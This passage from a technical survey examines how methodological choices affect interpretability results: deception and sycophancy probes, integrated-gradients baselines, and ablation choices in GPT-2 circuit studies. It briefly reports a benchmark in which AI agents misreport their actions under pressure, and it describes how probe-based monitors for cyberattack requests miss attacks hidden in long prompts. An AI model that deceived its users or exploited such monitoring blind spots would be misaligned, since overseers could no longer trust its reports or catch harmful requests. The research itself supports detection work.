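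The share also depends on which options the researchers tried. Suppose two prompts give AUCs of 0.48 and 0.88 at one layer, and 0.52 and 0.92 at another. The prompt then accounts for 99 percent of the variance and the layer for 1 percent. Now add an early layer at which both prompts give 0.50. The layer's share rises to 26 percent and the prompt's falls to 50, although the original four results have not changed. (The remaining quarter is an interaction, because the prompt matters at two of the layers but not at the third.)

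The three layers in the Gemma experiment all lie between about half and three-quarters of the way through the model, so the 2.7 percent figure means that moving the probe within this region made little difference on average. It doesn't show that a probe would work as well near the input or the output.

Bajwa and Poesio tried all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out parts of the training data, a deception probe had an AUC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Comparing three layers from this range would show almost no variance in AUC. But scores this close to the maximum could hide differences between layers that would appear on new kinds of deception. The best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for recognizing high-stakes situations.

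The prompt's share also depends on which prompts were tested. The 57 prompt pairs that Natarajan and colleagues generated include seven about behaviours other than deception, such as joking and role-play. A probe trained on jokes should be bad at detecting lies, so any of these seven pairs used in the experiment would have increased the prompt's share.

### Standardized, raw and unit-length activations

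All 2,000 probes used standardized activations, so the experiment cannot show whether standardization matters. In principle, a linear probe does not need it, because every probe on standardized activations has an exact equivalent on raw ones. If $h_j$ is dimension $j$ of the raw activation, $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation and $z$ is the standardized activation, the score $w^\top z$ equals $\sum_j (w_j/\sigma_j)h_j$ plus a constant.

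Training still differs between the raw and standardized versions, because the logistic regression includes a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ that discourages large weights. On raw activations, a dimension with a standard deviation of 100 can change the score a lot with a tiny weight, so the penalty favors it over a dimension with a standard deviation of 1. Standardization removes this advantage. A reported $\lambda$ is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the scaling. Natarajan and colleagues found that $\lambda = 1$ worked best, while Bajwa and Poesio kept the original probe's value of 10. Both used standardized activations.

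The means subtracted during standardization matter less. Testing a trained probe with different means shifts every score by the same constant, which does not affect the AUC but would change which responses exceed a fixed alarm threshold.

The closest available test concerns a different kind of normalization. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear probes on raw activations $h$, on unit-length activations $h/\|h\|$, and on the length $\|h\|$ alone. They used seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was 81.6 percent with raw activations, 81.1 percent at unit length and 53.8 percent with length alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling to unit length never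 lowered accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points and sometimes raised it slightly. Probes on length alone stayed near chance, at 45 to 58 percent.

This is good evidence that the length of an activation contributes little to these probes, but two things limit how far the result generalizes. First, the paper does not report which token the probes read. Its steering directions come from the last prompt token, where lengths vary by only 6 to 9 percent in the Llama and Qwen models. If the probes read that token too, dividing by length was close to dividing by a constant in those models. Gemma 2 9B is a harder test because its lengths vary by 53 percent at that token. Dividing by length still lowered its probes' scores by at most 0.9 points, although those probes were already weak. Second, an instruction-pair probe averages over many positions, and lengths vary far more between positions than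 at the last one.

Dividing each activation by its length preserves its direction, whereas standardizing each dimension changes it. The small effect of dividing by length is therefore weak evidence about the effect of standardizing.

### Averaging tokens or reading the last one

Token selection accounted for the smallest share of variance on both models. The five rules used the first 5 response tokens, the first 10, all but the last 10, all but the last 5, or only the chat template tokens (the markers that separate speakers). No rule kept every response token, so the 0.6 percent does not measure the effect of dropping the last five. No rule used only the final token either, which is a common choice elsewhere.

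Bajwa and Poesio compared that choice with averaging over all the tokens they kept, and found much larger differences:

| Test set | Logistic regression, last token | Logistic regression, average | Difference of means, last token | Difference of means, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.959 | 0.992 |
| Role-playing | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.669 | 0.654 |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.802 |

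The values are AUCs. "Difference of means" is a simpler probe whose direction is the mean deceptive (or sycophantic) activation minus the mean honest one.

For deception, averaging over tokens improved the logistic regression by about 0.15 on both test sets. With the difference of means, it helped on one test set and slightly hurt on the other. A decomposition based on only one type of probe would not show this interaction. For sycophancy, using the last token worked better with both types of probe. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to their data, in which sycophantic and candid replies share a template and differ mainly in the final word. Averaging dilutes that difference with tokens that are nearly the same in both.

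They also found dilution in their high-stakes data. Chat-template tokens made up 53 percent of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes, so the researchers excluded them. Researchers could easily leave this kind of token filtering out of a paper.

### Combining scores over long inputs

Averaging works less well as the text gets longer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a malicious request may be a few sentences within a large body of code.

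Suppose a request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, which suggests an attack. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for harmless text. The maximum would be 5 in both cases, but using it causes more false alarms on longer texts, because they offer more chances for a harmless token to score highly. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger an alarm 59 percent of the time.

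One compromise takes a linear probe trained with averaging and, when the probe is in use, computes an exponential moving average of its token scores:

$$e_j = \tfrac{1}{2} s_j + \tfrac{1}{2} e_{j-1}.$$

The prompt's score is the highest value of $e_j$. For further experiments, the researchers selected another compromise, which computes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average as the score. The weights come from attention, so the probe learns which tokens to emphasize. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had earlier used an unweighted version.

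| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

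The two linear methods, a plain average and a moving average, performed almost the same on short attacks. On long attacks, the plain average missed nearly everything, while the moving average caught almost all of them but raised many more false alarms. The moving average also flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8 percent for the plain average. Someone who tested the probes only on short attacks could reasonably conclude that the rule for combining scores was a minor detail.

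The rates also depend on how Kramár and colleagues set the alarm thresholds. They chose each threshold on a validation set without long prompts and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A different weighting would give different rates for the same probes.

The random starting values mattered much less than they did for CCS. Picking the best of 100 training runs on the validation set typically lowered the weighted test error by 0.003, while the gap between the average-score linear probe and the best design was 0.039. Part of that gap may come from a weak baseline. On a set of public classification tasks, the team's linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, whereas an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached about 0.95. The researchers think their training settings suited larger probes better. All the probes read a middle layer of the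 model, so these results don't show how the choice of layer affects performance.

### Where to set the alarm

A probe can have a high AUC and still miss most deception at the threshold someone would actually use, because AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its benchmark gives AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and adds pressures that might lead an agent to misreport what it did. An AI judge compares the agent's reports with the record of its actions and labels the deceptive ones.

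For the probes, Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations at layer 27. The activations therefore come from a model reading about the deception, not from the agent that committed it. They standardized the activations, trained logistic regressions on them and scored each transcript by its highest-scoring token.

On transcripts from Gemini agents, the probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979. How many of the 37 deceptive transcripts it caught depended on the false-alarm rate that the researchers allowed:

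| Allowed false-alarm rate | False claims caught | Any deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 17.9% (7 of 39) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 35.9% (14 of 39) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 74.4% (29 of 39) |

The last column is for a combined detector that also covers concealment and evasive wording, and has an AUC of 0.943. The exact percentages are uncertain because there are so few positive examples, but they depend heavily on the threshold.

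Two probes with similar AUCs can differ greatly at a strict threshold. On Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes data, a difference-of-means probe with averaged scores had an AUC of 0.962, and a logistic regression on the last token had 0.968. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the difference-of-means probe caught 40 percent of high-stakes examples and the logistic regression caught 68 percent.

Papers also need to state whether a false-alarm rate is per turn or per transcript. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds per turn but counted detections per transcript, and transcripts in their benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a rate of 5 percent per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 56 percent of harmless 16-turn transcripts. False alarms probably cluster in the same transcripts, which would make the actual figure lower.

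## The reference input in saliency maps and integrated gradients

Attribution methods score each part of an input by comparing it with a reference input, called the baseline, much as an instruction-pair probe learns from a contrast between two prompts. Researchers often display the scores as a saliency map, which highlights the most important pixels or words. The map doesn't show the baseline, so two maps of the same prediction can differ because of their baselines without readers being able to tell.

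### From gradients to integrated gradients

In a linear model, multiplying a feature by its coefficient gives its contribution to the output. Gradient-times-input extends this to neural networks by replacing the coefficient with the gradient of the output $F$:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a text model, researchers sum these products over all the dimensions of a token's embedding to get one score per token. The method takes only one forward and one backward pass, which is one reason *ABLE* (2026), a study that compares language models by their attributions, uses it by default.

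A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why this is a problem with a function that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so it gives $x$ no credit, even though the output depends only on $x$.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

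$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient of the flat-topped function is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in the output. This property, called completeness, holds in general:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

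Researchers approximate the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, and they recommend using completeness to check the approximation. They also advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, all-zero embeddings.

### The same total, split differently

Take $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(2, 3)$, where the output is 6. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, the path is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and vice versa, so

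$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha \, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 3.$$

Other baselines give different results:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | −3 | 9 |

Every row adds up to 6, and every baseline has an output of exactly zero, so neither completeness nor the near-zero rule favors one over another. With the baseline $(2, 0)$, $x_1$ gets nothing because it has the same value in the baseline and the input. With $(4, 0)$, its attribution is negative because $x_1$ decreases along the path. The baseline value of $x_2$ is 0 in all four rows, yet its attribution triples. Changing the baseline for one feature can therefore change the credit that another receives. (Gradient-times-input gives each feature 6,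 for a total of 12, twice the output.)

Mathematical arguments for integrated gradients don't settle which baseline to use either. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that theirs is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. But these results concern how to divide up the output once someone has chosen a baseline.

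### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a test in which the data change but the model's predictions do not. They add the same vector $m$ to every input and subtract $w^\top m$ from the bias $b$ of each first-layer neuron, where $w$ holds the neuron's weights. The two changes cancel:

$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b.$$

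All later computation is then identical, and so are the gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give identical attributions too.

They tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.3 percent accuracy, subtracting 1 from the pixel values so that they ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Raw gradients, Guided BackProp, PatternNet and PatternAttribution passed the test. Gradient-times-input failed because it multiplies the unchanged gradient by the shifted pixel value. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network and implicitly uses a zero reference, also failed.

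For integrated gradients, the outcome depended on the reference. An all-zero image failed, but an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset passed, because that value shifts with the data and leaves $x - x'$ unchanged. The digits are white on black, so "zero baseline" describes a black image in the original encoding and a white one in the shifted encoding. With a white reference, the white strokes of the digit get no attribution.

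The same ambiguity can arise in an ordinary image pipeline. If researchers subtract the average training image before running the network, an all-zero input represents that average image, not a black one.

Kindermans and colleagues also used shifts that varied from pixel to pixel. When they added a pattern of checkered boxes, the boxes appeared in the heatmaps for gradient-times-input and for integrated gradients with either reference. When they based the shift on a hand-drawn cat, the heatmaps showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from the covariance of the data, was the only attribution method to pass these tests.

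The failures of integrated gradients come from the reference, not the integration. If the researchers had added $m$ to the baseline as well as to the inputs, every attribution would have stayed the same. Kindermans and colleagues also note that normalizing the data to undo the shift would let many of the methods pass, though it might not help with other transformations.

### Black, blurred and random images

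Even when everyone agrees on the encoding, a black baseline gives no attribution to black pixels. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show this in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, where the black pixels on a correctly recognized killer whale get none. A baseline of any other single color does the same to pixels of that color. In a medical model with a zero baseline, a blood sugar level of zero would get no attribution, although it would be fatal.

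They compared several alternatives on an image classifier:

- The valid image farthest from the input avoids matching pixels, but it contains a lot of information about the original.
- A blurred copy removes detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbors hardly change, so it favors edges and fine texture.
- Random noise matches some pixels by chance, which researchers can correct by averaging the attributions over many random baselines.
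- Images from the training set can also serve as baselines. Averaging over them, a method called expected gradients, compares the input with typical data but needs more samples to give a stable result.

Choosing the most convincing map is risky. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on digits whose class was also encoded in a corner patch. The network relied heavily on the patch, but an edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a map closer to what people would expect.

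Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 images and measured how quickly the score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise outperformed most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers replaced the removed pixels with blurred ones. Because the test must replace removed pixels with some value, it may favor attributions that used a similar value as their baseline. The researchers did not conclude that any baseline was best.

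Later work supports this concern. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the replacement value can change which attribution method ranks first, even for linear models. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three methods on 500 images, using a score that rewards a method when adding its top-ranked pixels restores the prediction quickly and removing them destroys it quickly:

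| Method | Zero image | Average color | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The guided version looks much better than ordinary integrated gradients when the reference is a zero image, but slightly worse when it is a blurred copy. The spectral method, which the paper introduces, varies least across references but still comes second when the reference is the average color.

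### Zeros, padding, masks and other sentences

Unlike a black image, which is a valid image, an embedding of zeros does not correspond to any token, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged. They defended the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero is the natural limit.

Other researchers have used padding tokens, mask tokens or whole sentences. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-text token and describes it as neutral. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token in a diffusion language model. Because the model is trained to fill in masked positions, it learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". The paper argues that ordinary language models, which predict the next token, have no equivalent.

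For text, even a "zero" baseline can mean either a vector of zeros or the embedding of token ID 0. For one of its methods, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) replaces every token ID with 0 and uses the corresponding embeddings. In GPT-2, token ID 0 is an exclamation mark. For integrated gradients, the paper reports only that it used the default baseline of Captum, an open-source attribution library, so readers have to find the right version of the code to learn what the baseline was.

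In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tested zeros, the average embedding, padding tokens and mask tokens as baselines for a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. For each baseline, they removed the top-ranked words from about 4,700 short texts, or kept only those words, and measured how much the model's rating changed. Zeros, averages and padding performed about equally well, while masks were consistently and significantly worse.

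This is surprising, since RoBERTa learns a mask token during training. But that training hides only about 15 percent of the tokens at a time, so a fully masked text is still unlike anything in the training data. The study also measured how well the rankings performed, not how similar they were, so two baselines could produce different word rankings and still get the same score.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) compared the rankings from two reference inputs, though it did not compare zeros, padding and masks with one another. The experiment used OLMoE, an open language model, and its answers to 120 factual questions. When a model generates text, each new token becomes part of the input for the next one. The first reference set every embedding to zero. The second set only the prompt embeddings to zero and kept the real embeddings of the tokens the model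 had already generated.

The two rankings of the prompt tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63, where 1 means an identical order, and their top-five lists overlapped by 56 percent. This change of reference works like the move from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ in the product example. The generated tokens now receive exactly zero credit, and the credit for the prompt tokens changes even though their own reference values stay the same.

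Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and this selection can switch abruptly along the path. With 200 steps, the attributions still missed the change in output by a median of 47 percent, compared with 17 percent when Nguyen held the selection fixed. Even so, for 91 percent of the explained tokens, the rankings predicted the effect of deleting input tokens better than random rankings did.

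Explaining a token's probability instead of its logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability, also changed the ranking about as much as changing the baseline did (a correlation of 0.62).

A baseline of zero embeddings can also concentrate attribution on the first token. In Nguyen's all-zero condition, chat-template tokens received 36 percent of the total attribution, much of it on the first token, while the question received 25 percent. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which proposes a rival method, also reports that attention sinks dominate integrated gradients in language models when the baseline is zero. Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first, that receive a lot of attention but carry little content.

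### Different baselines, different questions

Researchers can reply that baseline dependence is not a flaw, because people who choose different baselines are asking different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes this view and considers baseline dependence a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the one correct attribution.

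Both baselines in the product example give correct answers. The baseline $(0, 0)$ divides the credit for raising both features from zero, while $(2, 0)$ gives the effect of raising $x_2$ when $x_1$ is already 2.

Nguyen describes someone investigating a false statement in a model's summary of a document. If the reference replaces the earlier words of the summary as well as the document, those words may get most of the credit, which suggests a problem with how the model continues its own text. If the reference keeps those words unchanged, only the document can receive credit, and the attribution may point to a misleading passage in it. Someone who wants to know about the document but uses the first reference could wrongly conclude that the document played no part.

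The reply is convincing when the baseline represents an alternative that someone cares about. It is weaker for zero embeddings in an ordinary language model, because few people want to know how the output would change if every embedding shrank towards zero together, and the model has never been trained on such inputs. Using other prompts as references gives a clearer question: why did the model produce this output instead of its usual output for prompts of this kind?

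A claim such as "the model relied on this word" is incomplete without the reference input used for comparison. Readers also need to know whether the reference values apply before or after normalization, which tokens kept their real embeddings, and what the model outputs at the reference. If the model's score is 6 for the input and 4 for the reference, the attributions explain only the difference of 2.

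When references are sampled, readers also need to know where the samples came from and how many there were. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a model's uncertainty about multiple-choice questions to individual tokens, reports 256 training prompts as references and 512 samples for one of its models. It also lists the tokens it excluded, such as punctuation and padding. It tests the attributions by setting the top-ranked token's embedding to zero, which is a different reference from the one used to compute them. Readers can see this difference only because the paper reports both references.

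## Ablation choices and the name-completion circuit in GPT-2

Ablation also needs a reference value, which replaces an activation inside the model rather than the input. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check how well the circuit alone performs the task. The result depends on which parts they replace, what they replace them with, and how they score the outputs. One of the most studied circuits completes sentences with a name in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

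### The circuit and its score

The task, indirect object identification, is to supply the missing name at the end of a sentence, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured GPT-2 small's performance with the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, the average logit difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

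Researchers traced GPT-2's name completion to 26 attention heads by working backwards from the output. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the correct answer less likely, and backup heads that take over when the regular name movers are ablated. Because of these backups, ablating all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent. Ablation can therefore change which components produce the answer and make an important component look unnecessary.

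To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads and left the MLPs intact. They then computed the logit difference recovered:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{repeated}}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{repeated}}\right]}$$

Here $F$ stands for the logits after ablation, $M$ for those of the full model, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's value. Scores above 100 percent are possible because ablation can remove components that reduce the logit difference. A negative score means the ablated model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average.

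A score closer to 100 percent does not always indicate a better circuit. A smaller version without the backup and opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it matched the model less closely than the 26-head circuit when the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the model. The 26-head circuit matched the model well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but a targeted search found sets whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

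### Four kinds of replacement

Let $h(x)$ be the output of a component on prompt $x$. Researchers commonly replace it in one of four ways:

- **Zero ablation** sets it to a vector of zeros.
- **Noise ablation** adds random noise to the prompt's token embeddings and uses the value of $h$ that results.
- **Mean ablation** uses the average of $h$ over a reference set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation** uses the value of $h$ on one other prompt, often a "corrupted" version of $x$ with different names.

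Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever the prompts have in common. They decided against zero ablation because it gave noisy results and because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant.

The choice of reference prompts therefore matters. Every prompt in the task repeats a name, so an average over these prompts would still carry the information that a name was repeated. To remove that information, the researchers averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They computed a separate average for each sentence template so that the replacement at each position kept the right grammatical information.

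### Nodes, edges and token positions

A transformer's components form a graph. Each attention head or MLP is a node, and an edge runs from each node to every later one that reads its output. Ablating a node replaces its output for all of those later components, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one. Researchers can also restrict a circuit to certain token positions, so that a head might belong to it only at the second "John".

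*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies on these and related choices and found that no two used the same method. Six resampled activations, while Wang and colleagues used means. Three of the six started from a normal prompt and inserted activations from a corrupted one. The other three did the reverse, which is a weaker test of a circuit because information from the normal prompt can also reach the output through edges outside the circuit.

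In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of edges can matter. They tested the edges shared by several circuits for a copying task in five open language models from the Pythia family. Keeping only those edges gave an accuracy of 12 to 62 percent. Keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the set raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. The second method tests a much larger circuit, so a paper that reports its accuracy as the result for the shared edges alone misdescribes what was tested.

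### How far the 87 percent moves

Miller and colleagues repeated the test of the name-completion circuit with other reasonable methods. The circuit and the model stayed the same, but the score changed:

| Change in method | Effect on logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower (statistically significant for nodes only) |
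| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent and others below 0. Ablating edges at the specified token positions most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, and its median score was well over 100 percent. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made the original team less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

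The original averages used only about seven reference prompts per template. The score kept rising as the reference set grew, so a reader who doesn't know the set's size cannot reproduce the 87 percent.

The order of averaging matters because some prompts have very small logit differences. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 0.5. Averaging first gives $4.5/5.1$, or 88 percent. Taking percentages first gives 80 and 500 percent, which average to 290 percent. In the actual data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

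The same paper shows that resampling can add information as well as remove it. In one task, Pythia-2.8B has to name an athlete's sport from three options. Mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy at about 33 percent, the same as guessing. Resampling left it at 0 percent, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and so gave the model evidence for a wrong answer.

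### One program with two correct circuits

One could reply that some of these methods are wrong, and that the correct circuit does not depend on the test. Miller and colleagues examined this idea with a tiny transformer called X-Proportion, whose weights come from compiling a program instead of from training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

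Because the program is known, researchers can check what each edge does. One edge runs from the input to the attention head that computes the proportion, and the head uses it only for each token's position. Zero ablation destroys this information, so a circuit found with that method must include the edge. Resample ablation replaces the activation with one from another input, where the positions are the same, so the output does not change and the circuit can leave the edge out.

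The choice of ablation affected an evaluation by Conmy and colleagues (2023). They tested whether three circuit-finding algorithms could recover the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms searched with resampling. None fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the ground truth and made all three algorithms work on edges, all three recovered that circuit perfectly.

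In GPT-2, zero ablation similarly tests for both the mechanism that predicts a name should come next and the one that selects which name, while mean ablation tests only for the second. This explains the differences between kinds of replacement well, but not everything in the table above. For example, averaging over 100 reference prompts instead of seven does not define a new task.

### Choosing the least harmful constant

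Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to choose the replacement value. They distinguish two ways ablation can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the component was carrying, and only this harm shows how important the component is. Spoofing inserts misleading information, as when resampling pointed the model to the wrong sport.

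To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x; a)$ is the model's output when the component has the fixed value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference from the normal output. Zero, mean and resample ablation also use values that do not depend on the current prompt, so none of them can do less damage on average than $a^*$. This holds for resampling because its expected damage is an average over values of $a$, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum.

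For the median attention head or MLP on the name-completion task, optimal ablation caused 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 11 percent as much as zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. If they are right, most of the damage those methods caused for a typical component was a side effect of the replacement.

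Their method, optimal ablation, also makes the human-built circuit look better. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29 percent less error than the human-built one. Under the other methods they tested, a search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 percent less error. They consider this a point in favor of optimal ablation, since people selected the human-built circuit after studying the mechanism in detail. The argument is weaker for anyone who doubts that this circuit is right.

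Researchers using optimal ablation must still decide what counts as part of the task. They fit the constants on the task's prompts, so the constants can supply information that all these prompts share, including the fact that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues had chosen their reference prompts to remove the information about repetition. The best constants also depend on the circuit, which makes the method impractical for algorithms that test a long series of candidate circuits.

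### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A distorted score would matter less if it still ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with the name-completion circuit and other published circuits. They made alternatives of equal size by swapping some of each circuit's components for others. They then compared pairs of circuits by how closely their output probabilities matched the full model's and by how often they gave an acceptable answer on new prompts. For name completion, only the full model's answer counted as acceptable, even if it was wrong. The table shows how often the circuit with the closer match in probabilities gave fewer acceptable answers.

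| Pairs compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: two alternatives | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Names: published circuit and alternative | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Years: two alternatives | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Years: published circuit and alternative | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |

In the "years" task, GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", and any later year counts as acceptable. Zero ablation ranked more than half of these pairs wrongly, while mean ablation was almost as good as resampling. On the name-completion task, mean ablation made the most errors, so results on one task would not have shown a researcher which method to trust on the other.

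The comparison favors resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure answers on the new prompts. That may explain part of its advantage, but not the errors that occurred with resampling. To test whether altered inputs caused these errors, the researchers restored some of the full model's original signals in 100 cases where the error persisted, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

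### Crossing seven choices

These studies mostly vary a few choices at a time. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale crossed seven of them in a multiverse analysis of the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, taking every option from a published implementation:

- seven objectives for discovering the circuit
- seven ablation methods
- four kinds of corrupted prompt, used by five of the ablation methods
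- four evaluation metrics
- three thresholds, which determine the circuit's size
- two prompt variants
- five random seeds, which determine the sample of prompts

Five ablation methods, each with four kinds of corrupted prompt, and two methods that use no corrupted prompt make 22 combinations. The plan had $7 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 18{,}480$ specifications. An error in the software library crashed every run with one discovery objective, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and for the other 8,279 (52.3 percent), no circuit met the threshold.

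Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour is concentrated and how many components it involves. There were nine possible claims:

| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The two most common claims contradict each other. One places the behaviour in many components in the early layers, and the other in a few components in the late layers.

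Mahale summarizes the disagreement with a flip rate, the probability that two different specifications lead to different claims. If $n_c$ specifications lead to claim $c$ and there are $N$ in total, it is

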